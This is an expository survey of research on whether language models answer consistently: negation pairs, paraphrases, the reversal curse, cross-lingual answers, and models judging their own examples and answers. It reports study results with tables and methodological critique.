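The 2019 rates no longer describe the best models on simple negations. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), since extended to newer models, includes pairs of statements about a picture, one negating the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer to both statements in fewer than 10% of pairs. The rate was as high as 87% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, compared with 50% for guessing.

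Contradictions are more common when the connection between two questions depends on understanding the scene. For *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), Jing, Zhou and colleagues wrote pairs of questions with a language model's help and had people check them. In one example, a model answers that a batter has hit the ball, then that the ball is flying towards him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, answered both questions correctly in 71.0% of pairs and exactly one in 23.2%. It got both wrong in the remaining pairs, which Jing and colleagues count as consistent.

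These numbers allow a rough comparison with 2019. When GPT-4.1 got one question of a pair right, it got the other right about 86% of the time, compared with 72.5% to 75.0% for the networks Ribeiro and colleagues tested. The same calculation gives 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer questions are harder, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 53%.

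Jing and colleagues then trained this small model with a reward for agreement. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of questions about 5,000 photographs and supplied answers, some of them wrong. The model received one point for matching GPT-4.1's answer and half a point if its answers to the two questions agreed. The share of test pairs with both answers right rose from 33.2% to 64.4%. It rose to 61.7% when the model received points for agreement alone.

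Those gains don't show how much the reward for agreement contributed, because the researchers lowered its weight but never removed it. When they replaced GPT-4.1's pairs with ordinary training questions, the share of test pairs with both answers right reached only 41.7%. Language models had written both the training and the test questions, so the doubt from 2019 remains about whether a model learns the relation or the style of question. On V*Bench, a separate test of visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 80.2%, but training on the ordinary questions also raised it to 75.4%.

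A model's answer can also change with the form in which it receives information. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same problems presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. The image's colour and resolution affected how well models did even when they had read the words in it correctly.

The newest models still rarely get a whole set of related answers right. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) contains human-written groups of about seven counting questions on photographs with mirrors or glass. One photograph shows five cats if reflections count. Three are directly visible and two are reflections, but one reflection is of a cat that is also directly visible, so there are four real cats. The best of 40 models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.4% of groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra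 did so in 3.4%, and people averaged 96.0%.

Low scores here don't necessarily mean that the answers contradict one another. If a model got each question right 75% of the time, independently, it would get every question right in about 13% of groups of seven. But answering the questions separately does seem to lower the score. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B all the questions in a group in one request, the share of groups it got entirely right rose from 7.4% to 24.0%.

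## The same fact asked in other words, in reverse and in another language

The questions about pictures and passages covered different facts that had to be consistent with each other. A tester can also ask for a single fact twice, changing only the wording, the direction or the language. The model must then recall the fact from its training, without a picture or passage to consult.

### Other words

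In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in sentences covering 38 kinds of fact. For example, the blanks in "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___" both stand for the network that first showed the series, so a consistent model must give the same answer for both. This rule applies to every pair of paraphrases, so the global and conditional violation rates are equal.

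Elazar and colleagues measured consistency as the share of pairs of sentences about the same fact for which the model gave the same answer. A kind of fact with n sentences gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each subject, so eight sentences make 28 pairs. The study used only the 31 kinds of fact with a single right answer, which excluded shared borders, for example, because a country can border several others. It tested BERT and related models, which had to choose from a list of suitable answers.

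| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

BERT-large gave two different answers for almost four in ten pairs of paraphrases. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it also called him "a Luxembourg-born person". It gave the same answer for 92% of pairs about capitals and 44% of pairs about owners. Even when two sentences differed only in tense or word order, its answers matched 78.7% of the time. Bad paraphrases explain little of this, because graduate students accepted 95.5% of a sample as paraphrases.

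Most of these disagreements are contradictions, since a person can't be born in both Amsterdam and Luxembourg. Some of the contradictions are between guesses, because the models couldn't decline to answer. But guessing explains only part of the problem, since BERT-large's consistency was just 65.2% even on facts that it got right in at least one wording, compared with 48.1% on facts that it got wrong in every wording.

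Elazar and colleagues also tried a form of relational training that penalizes a model for answering reworded sentences differently. Combined with ordinary training on the same sentences, the penalty raised BERT-base's consistency from 58.2% to 64.0% on kinds of fact that were not in the training. Ordinary training alone raised it to 60.9%. The penalty alone raised it to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%, which is worse than always giving the most common answer.

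Recent models seem much less sensitive to wording, although the evidence is indirect. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some questions stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and others used more natural wording. None of the 104 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference in performance between the two. The models could still contradict themselves, because a model could do equally well overall on both wordings while getting different facts right.

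### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son. They argue that a language model that learns "A is B" in training does not automatically learn "B is A", and they call this failure the *reversal curse*.

"A is B" is shorthand here for a relation between A and B, and the rule concerns that relation and its proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that merely swapping the two names may produce a statement that does not follow. For example, swapping the names in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" gives the false statement "Tom Cruise is the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

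Berglund and colleagues controlled what a model had seen by inventing people and writing sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for 30 others the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of people appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. After training GPT-3 further on these sentences, they asked it new questions in both orders.

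| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name. The reverse scores are close to zero in both rows. A model might still have learned something too weak to affect its answer, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and to a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. Adding more facts and more wordings did not help either.

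GPT-3 models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" in the prompt and then asked who the director was, models of every size scored 100%. In the other direction, the smallest scored 96.67% and the rest 100%. A model can find the description in the prompt and copy the name next to it, but after training it has only whatever changes the sentence left in its parameters. Very old models may fail even with the fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still strongly prefers a wrong name when it has to reverse a father-son relation stated just before.

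In the second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of those parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs.

The 33% covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so on these pairs it scored 100% in one direction and 33% in the other. This exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out any parents whom GPT-4 could link to the celebrity only in the reverse direction. Some answers counted as failures may also have correctly named the celebrity's brother or sister, although asking ten times makes this less likely. GPT-4's training may also have made it avoid discussing private individuals. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the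 child.

### Missing answers and contradictions

A failure to reverse a fact need not be a contradiction. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 was asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it replied, "I'm sorry, I don't have that information." GPT-4 failed to retrieve a fact that it could state in the other direction, but it said nothing false about the family, and its reply is consistent with the statement that she is Tom Cruise's mother. The prompt in the celebrity experiment told GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" when it didn't know.

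Naming someone else as her son would not contradict the first answer either, since she could have two sons. GPT-4 would contradict itself if it said that she had no children or that her only child was someone else. GPT-4 failed 67% of the reverse questions. Some of these failures may be contradictions, but the score does not separate them from missing answers, so it is not a violation rate in the sense of the earlier sections.

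The invented people make contradictions easier to produce, because each description fits only one person. A model contradicts itself if it says Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and then names another director. GPT-3 may often have done this. Choosing at random from the 30 right names would have scored 3.3%, but GPT-3 scored 0.0%, perhaps because it had learned to write only other people's names after a description.

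### Why the order in training matters

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Training a model on "A is B" adjusts its parameters to make B more likely after A. This may attach information about B to the model's representation of A. The adjustment does not depend on whether the model will later have to produce A after B, so it does not favor attaching information about A to the representation of B.

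*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The model's parameters form a table in which one block stores the forward facts and another would need to store the reverse ones. Training on forward facts alone fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. The model then scores the right answer to a reverse question no higher than any wrong one, just as GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random name.

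This explanation suggests two repairs, one of which is to change the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tests than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues add that collecting more text would not solve the problem, since most facts are so rare that even the whole internet may state them in only one order.

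The other repair changes what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. When the training sentences put invented people's names first, GLM answered about 80% of reverse questions correctly and Llama answered 0%. A new training method, BICO, raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

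Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what a model learns when its training objective changes. They trained models on most facts in both directions and on the rest in only one, then tested them on the missing reversals. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0%. The researchers also tried two other objectives. One had a model fill in blanks. The other gave a next-token model a sentence with blanks followed by the complete sentence, so it had to work out the missing words before writing them.

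| Test | Filling in blanks | Blanked sentence, then full sentence | Either method, never blanking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the researchers never blanked out the first name, A, so the model never had to produce A from B, and every reverse score fell to zero. The successful methods therefore work by training the model in the reverse direction, not by getting it to infer the reverse from the forward fact.

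Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity while they recalled a fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, as if the network had stored two separate facts. A simple classifier could not reliably tell whether a step between patterns led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. It could detect only linear relations, so a nonlinear link remains possible. Still, a model that stores the two directions separately can answer both correctly, then contradict itself after later training changes only one of them.

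### Human memory

People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and cite psychological studies in which people recalled sequences less well in reverse. But recalling a list backwards requires remembering the order of all its items, whereas naming Tom Cruise from his mother's name takes one step. The researchers know of no human effect as stark as the drop from 96.7% to 0.1%.

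Calderon and colleagues suggest a closer parallel, the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows a name but cannot produce it. Such a person can often recognise the name when someone says it, or recall it after thinking for a while. The recent models show both patterns.

### Reverse questions with and without reasoning

To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do so for 95% to 98% of the facts. They then asked the models about the stored facts in both directions. For example, a direct question is where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

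Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, direct recall rose by about 12 points and reverse recall by about 19, which shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, all of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

These failures are mostly contradictions, unlike GPT-4's reply about Tom Cruise. Calderon and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so a model failed a question only if it gave wrong answers at least as often as right ones. They also checked that each question has a single right answer, so naming the wrong band in reply to a reverse question contradicts a right answer to the direct one. The recall rates imply that GPT-5 without reasoning passed the direct questions but failed the reverse ones for between 9% and 26% of stored facts. With reasoning, it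 did so for between about 2% and 7%.

Reasoning may help by turning a reverse question into several forward ones. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason before answering questions about facts from its training. When asked which of Berglund and colleagues' invented people fit a description, the model could think of a person, recall that person's description and stop if it matched the one in the question. The model got better at reverse questions, but still did worse than when the facts were in the prompt. This method depends on thinking of the right name, which is easier when the answer is a famous band than when it is one of many unfamiliar people.

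In a multiple-choice format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall. The evidence does not settle this, because a multiple-choice question supplies the names. A model that knows only the forward facts could recall where Oasis and the other three bands first played, then pick the right band without having stored any link from the club to the band.

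GPT-5's gap may be small because it trained on many of the facts in both directions, since facts on Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in other orders. Newer models can still fail to reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. When Coda-Forno and colleagues used ordinary training to teach new facts in one order to Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, its reverse scores were near zero.

### Other languages

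A model should give the same answer to a factual question when it is translated, just as when it is paraphrased. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested whether GPT-3.5 does this in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. They had GPT-3.5 translate the questions itself, reasoning that a model should treat its own translation as equivalent to the original. Native speakers judged the translations mostly accurate.

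Differences in accuracy force some disagreement. If a model is right on 80% of questions in English and 60% in Swedish, at least 20% of the questions must have a right answer in English and a wrong one in Swedish. The two sets of answers can then agree on at most 80%. In general,

highest possible consistency = 1 − |accuracy in language 1 − accuracy in language 2|.

This gives a minimum for the number of disagreements, whereas the sum of the error rates, used earlier, gives a maximum.

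In one test, the difference in accuracy accounts for almost everything. GPT-3.5 added numbers written as words correctly 99.4% of the time in English and 19.2% in Swedish. Its answers could agree on at most 19.8% of the sums, and they agreed on 19.4%. The other tests are different:

| Question | Accuracy, English / Swedish | Highest possible consistency | Observed consistency | Same English question twice |
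|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of a company's headquarters | 78.2% / 71.8% | 93.6% | 84.8% | 97.4% |
| Writer's year of birth | 76.2% / 74.3% | 98.1% | 77.3% | 87.1% |
| Olympic medallist, 100 metres | 55.4% / 50.7% | 95.3% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
| Olympic medallist, downhill skiing | 37.6% / 33.3% | 95.7% | 59.8% | 88.9% |
| Atomic number, given a place in the periodic table | 37.8% / 41.1% | 96.7% | 70.0% | 91.1% |

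GPT-3.5 was almost equally accurate about writers in both languages, yet it gave different answers for more than a fifth of them. The last column shows how much answers varied between runs. Asking about the same writers twice in English produced different answers 12.9% of the time, so randomness may explain more than half of the disagreement on writers and about a quarter of it on downhill skiing. For skiing, consistency was only 61.5% even when GPT-3.5 reworded the question in English.

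Some of the disagreements are not contradictions. Ohmer and colleagues print the first ten mismatches between the English and Swedish answers about writers. In seven, the model gave two different years, which cannot both be right. In two, it gave a year in English and said in Swedish that it had no information. In the other, it gave the same year both times, but the scoring program missed the match because the Swedish answer was a full sentence. Some athletes' names also failed to match because of spelling, as with "Valeriy Borzov" and "Valeri Borzov". The table therefore somewhat overstates how often GPT-3.5 contradicted itself.

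GPT-3.5 seems to have learned some facts separately in each language. It generally did better when the language matched the subject. When asked in Dutch about Dutch writers, for example, it scored almost 4 points above its average for those writers across languages. Its answers were also more consistent across languages when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. The model can give the same right answer in two languages because it learned the fact in each, whereas the same mistake in both is more likely to come from knowledge the languages share.

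Newer models still give different answers in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, every question 20 times in each language. It then measured the distance between the mixtures of answers in each pair of languages, where 0 means the mixtures are identical. The average distance was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Averaged by kind of fact, it was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for occupations.

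These distances can be above zero without any contradiction, so they are not violation rates. Two samples of 20 answers will rarely match exactly, even in the same language. A person can also have two occupations, so "writer" in one language and "politician" in another may both be right. Capitals are a better test of contradiction, and the models' answers about them disagreed least between languages.

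*MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, found that a model's answers in another language usually match its English answers more often than answers in an average pair of languages match each other. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but not always. On MultiNLI, for example, GPT-4o was less accurate than several open models but about as consistent or more so.

Training can make a model's answers agree more across languages, but the gain depends on the method. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *PolyFact*, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on the right answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but not the highest consistency. DCO raised consistency most, but the gain did not carry over when the models had to write their own answers. The gains from pooling rewards across languages carried over best to freely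 written answers and to languages not used in training, at least for a model that was already multilingual. Pres and colleagues count both disagreement between languages and the reversal curse among the failures that relational training could address.

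## Defining a concept, applying it and judging one's own output

Asking for a fact in two ways tests one piece of information, such as where a band first played. A concept such as "haiku" is a rule that covers any number of cases, so a model can state the rule correctly and still misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this *potemkin understanding*, after sham villages that looked real only from the front.

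In the first example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it used words that don't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that they don't. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

The explanation and the final verdict are right and consistent with each other, but the verse contains a mistake. The verse conflicts with the verdict only if producing a poem on request counts as claiming that it fits the request. All the tests of self-judgment below rely on that assumption.

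### Why exams work for people

A teacher can judge whether a student understands haiku from a few questions, although there are endlessly many poems to ask about. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

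To make this precise, they consider all the texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that assigns each text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set S of texts that satisfies this condition:

if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

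A person who gets every text in S right must therefore understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every text in S right but is wrong about some other text. An exam that tests people's understanding well would then fail to test the model's. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such exams are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. It is enough, however, that any interpretation a model has is one a person could have.

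The argument has four premises:

- Each concept has one correct interpretation.
- People misunderstand it in only a few ways.
- The exam questions rule out all of those ways.
- Whoever takes the exam applies one fixed interpretation to every text.

The third premise is doubtful in this study, because the study uses a correct definition as its keystone. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students can memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes people's abilities to explain a task, perform it and spot mistakes in it as imperfectly correlated, but closely enough that one is reasonable evidence of the others. On either view, a person could define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

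Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and report that this improved its later performance only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding the concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet that standard only 35% of the time.

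### Correct definitions and wrong applications

The study covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to *classify* texts as examples of the concept or not, *generate* an example that met extra conditions, and *edit* a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

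Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is double the actual error rate, to account for guessing. If a model can answer a share k of yes/no questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − k)/2 of all the questions wrong, so doubling its error rate gives the share it guessed. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. The LessWrong post argues that doubling makes the results harder to interpret, but it halves all three rates, although the study doubled only the classification rate.

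The rates also depend heavily on the subject. The table averages the published rates for the seven models, with the classification rates halved.

| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The figure for generating game theory examples is probably high partly because the tasks impose conditions beyond the concepts themselves. One task requires a payoff table with three rows and three columns, no repeated numbers and a stated number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model that can define Pareto-optimal correctly can still fail to construct such a table. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory.

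For psychological biases, classification was the hardest task. The models had to find biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. Such judgments about a stranger's motives are open to dispute, so a model that disagrees with a two-to-one vote may still understand the bias.

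Each model generated only one example per concept, so its generation rate is based on at most 32 answers and has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects results from game theory.

No people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the concern that the tasks are too hard by showing mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they chose these examples to make that point. The LessWrong post describes the missing comparison as regrettable and includes a guess that people would fail less often than the models. Without data on people, the study can't show how much of the failure rate is specific to models.

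### An error rate, not a contradiction rate

Defining a concept correctly but misapplying it is only loosely connected to inconsistency. Suppose a model correctly defines a haiku and then accepts a poem whose second line has eight syllables. Both answers could be true if the line had seven, so the tester has to count the syllables to find the mistake. In the terms used earlier, the rule is "if the definition is correct, the application is correct", and checking it requires an answer key.

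The "if" part holds for 94.2% of definitions, so removing the other 5.8% can't change the average much. The published figures are therefore close to the models' ordinary error rates on the three tasks.

*PotARCin*, the puzzle evaluation described earlier, comes closer to a consistency test, because running a model's program shows automatically whether its other answers fit. The model also has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few demonstrations, so it can't easily succeed by repeating a textbook definition. Models still often contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. This is stronger evidence that a model can state a rule without following it than a failed haiku is.

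### Judging one's own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no answer key. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples for each of the 32 concepts, 2,880 texts in total. In a separate request, each model then judged whether each of its own texts was an example of the concept. If a model offers two words as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then denies that they rhyme this way, one of its two answers is wrong, whatever the correct definition is.

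They call the rate of disagreement *incoherence*, again doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The scores run from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, although the paper's text gives the minimum as 0.02. Halving the scores shows that the models disagreed with themselves on about 1.5% to 32% of their own texts. The first column of figures in the table shows these rates, and the second comes from another test, described below.

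| Model | Disagreed about its own examples | Disagreed when grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |

These disagreements also conflict with the fourth premise of the argument about exams, which is that each model applies a single interpretation, f. If GPT-4o treats the same text as an example when writing it and as a non-example when judging it, no single f describes both. Calling its understanding "wrong" is then incomplete, because the model has no stable understanding of the concept.

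The test can't distinguish a model that is confused about a concept from one that habitually answers "yes" or "no". Because half of the texts are non-examples, a model that always answered "yes" would disagree with itself 50% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 52% of the time, so it might have been close to guessing or have given nearly the same answer to everything. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports such a habit, which it calls a rejection bias, in six models that were much better at finding mistakes in definitions than at recognising correct ones. Separate rates for examples and non-examples would show whether Claude had a similar bias.

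Models that reason before they answer disagreed with themselves less. DeepSeek-R1's judgments conflicted with its own examples about a third as often as DeepSeek-V3's did. But R1 was no better at producing what the tasks asked for. It failed 39% of the generation tasks, compared with 38% for V3, and 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36%.

### Grading one's own answers

For the second column, Mancoridis and colleagues started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model got a question right, it wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them and graded its answers. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle mistake and graded that. The researchers counted a disagreement whenever a grade was not the expected one.

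In one case, a Claude model asked itself how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that they are third cousins, then marked this answer incorrect. The answer was right because the two share great-great-grandparents, so the error was in the grading.

Mancoridis and colleagues report an average of 0.62, which is again doubled and corresponds to disagreement on 31% of grades. They argue that this is a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a rejected answer means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, and the grader also misses some wrong answers. This works for answers that the model meant to be right but is less convincing for those it meant to be wrong. If the model tries to insert a mistake and fails, "correct" is the right grade but counts as a disagreement.

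The two tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o disagreed most often about their own examples but were among the three models with the lowest rates of inconsistency when grading their own answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on the first test and worst on the second. The second test is stricter, because the model has to spot subtle mistakes and may accept an answer only if all of its reasoning is correct. A model's consistency evidently depends on how its self-judgment is tested.

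### Agreement between generator and evaluator

Researchers had already compared models' answers with the models' own later judgments. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts with a simple version, in which a model answers a question and then states whether the answer is correct. The paper calls this version naive and adds randomness to one of the two steps. Without a safeguard of this kind, a model could score 100% by approving everything it wrote. *RankAlign* (2025) objects that the check covers only answers the model produced, and argues that a model's answers and judgments should agree about all the candidate answers.

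*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the method. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts from five collections of questions, with 3,951 test instances in total. In each instance, a model produces something that must meet a criterion, and the same model then has to confirm, in a separate request, that it does. A model's *generator-evaluator agreement* is how often it confirms this.

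In one of the 12 tests, the model gets a multiple-choice question, such as "What is 3 + 5?" with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11. It has to rewrite the question so that none of these options is right, for instance as "What is 3 + 15?", and add the option "None of the above". It then has to answer its own question. If it picks anything except "None of the above", either its rewritten question or its answer is wrong. For multiple-choice sources, Mancoridis and Hitzig kept only cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly, so the failures don't simply reflect ignorance of the original answer.

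Because the tests have different numbers of possible answers, they correct each agreement rate for guessing:

corrected agreement = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p is the observed rate and p₀ is the rate for guessing. With five options, p₀ is 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "None of the above" 77% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.71. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which means that GPT-5.2 chose the intended option in only about 30% of cases.

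In a similar test, the model had to change the question so that the option just before the original answer became correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, the reverse of their order on the first test. The standard errors are around 0.16, so this difference could be due to chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger difference on the first test.

The other ten tests end in a yes/no question. The table shows the uncorrected agreement, averaged across the ten models. Guessing would give 50%.

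| What the model has to write | What it then has to confirm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An example with attributes, at least one of them false | The example lacks some of them | 96% |
| An example of a concept | It is a valid example | 94% |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 90% |
| An example with attributes that are all true | The example has all of them | 89% |
| A list of a concept's properties | The concept reliably has them all | 89% |
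| A non-example of a concept | It is not a valid example | 83% |
| A right answer with right reasoning | Both are right | 83% |
| A list of examples | All of them are valid | 80% |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | Only the reasoning is wrong | 79% |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | 46% |

The averages hide large differences between models. When GPT-5 had written wrong reasoning for a right answer, it later confirmed this only 47% of the time, while GPT-4o always did. Mistral Large classified its own non-examples as non-examples only 28% of the time. In the six tests about examples and properties, Claude Sonnet 4.5's corrected scores ranged from 1.00 down to −0.48, far below guessing. Most of these individual scores are based on roughly 30 instances or fewer, so only the large gaps are reliable.

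Some of these failures are disagreements about how to grade an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and listed attributes such as "strategically important" and "frequently observed". It then answered that the example did not have all of these attributes. Whether a line on a pitch is strategically important is a matter of opinion, and a strict judge is more likely to reject at least one attribute when a list has several like this.

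Randomness explains some of the disagreement too. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 instances five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the most common outcome for that instance. Instances where the model usually disagreed with itself were slightly less stable than the rest.

### A bias towards "yes"

The consistent answer in all ten yes/no tests is "yes". For a non-example, the question is whether the text is an *invalid* example, and for wrong reasoning, it is whether the reasoning is *incorrect*. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get a perfect score on all ten. Correcting for guessing doesn't fix this, because the correction assumes that a model with no grasp of the concept answers "yes" half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated agreement from a tendency to approve.

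In the 2025 study, GPT-4o disagreed with itself on 32% of its own examples and non-examples, but in the 2026 study it agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests of the same general kind. A tendency to answer "yes" could produce both results. The 2025 test asked the same question about examples and non-examples, so such a tendency would lower the model's score. The concepts and prompts also differed between the studies, so this is only one possible explanation. Asking half of the 2026 questions in the opposite form would test it.

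The lowest score in the table has another possible cause. A model told to write incomplete reasoning may write complete reasoning instead, and would then be right to deny that anything is missing. Mancoridis and Hitzig had a language model check whether 200 outputs followed the instructions. It flagged 37, but the researchers reviewed ten of these by hand and found no real violations. That check covered only format, not whether the reasoning was incomplete.

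### Agreement and clinical mistakes

A model that agrees with its own earlier work may not be a safer checker of that work. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for aligning a model's roles as generator and validator, on the intuition that more consistency will also mean more accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested a related idea on medical conversations and found the opposite pattern across models.

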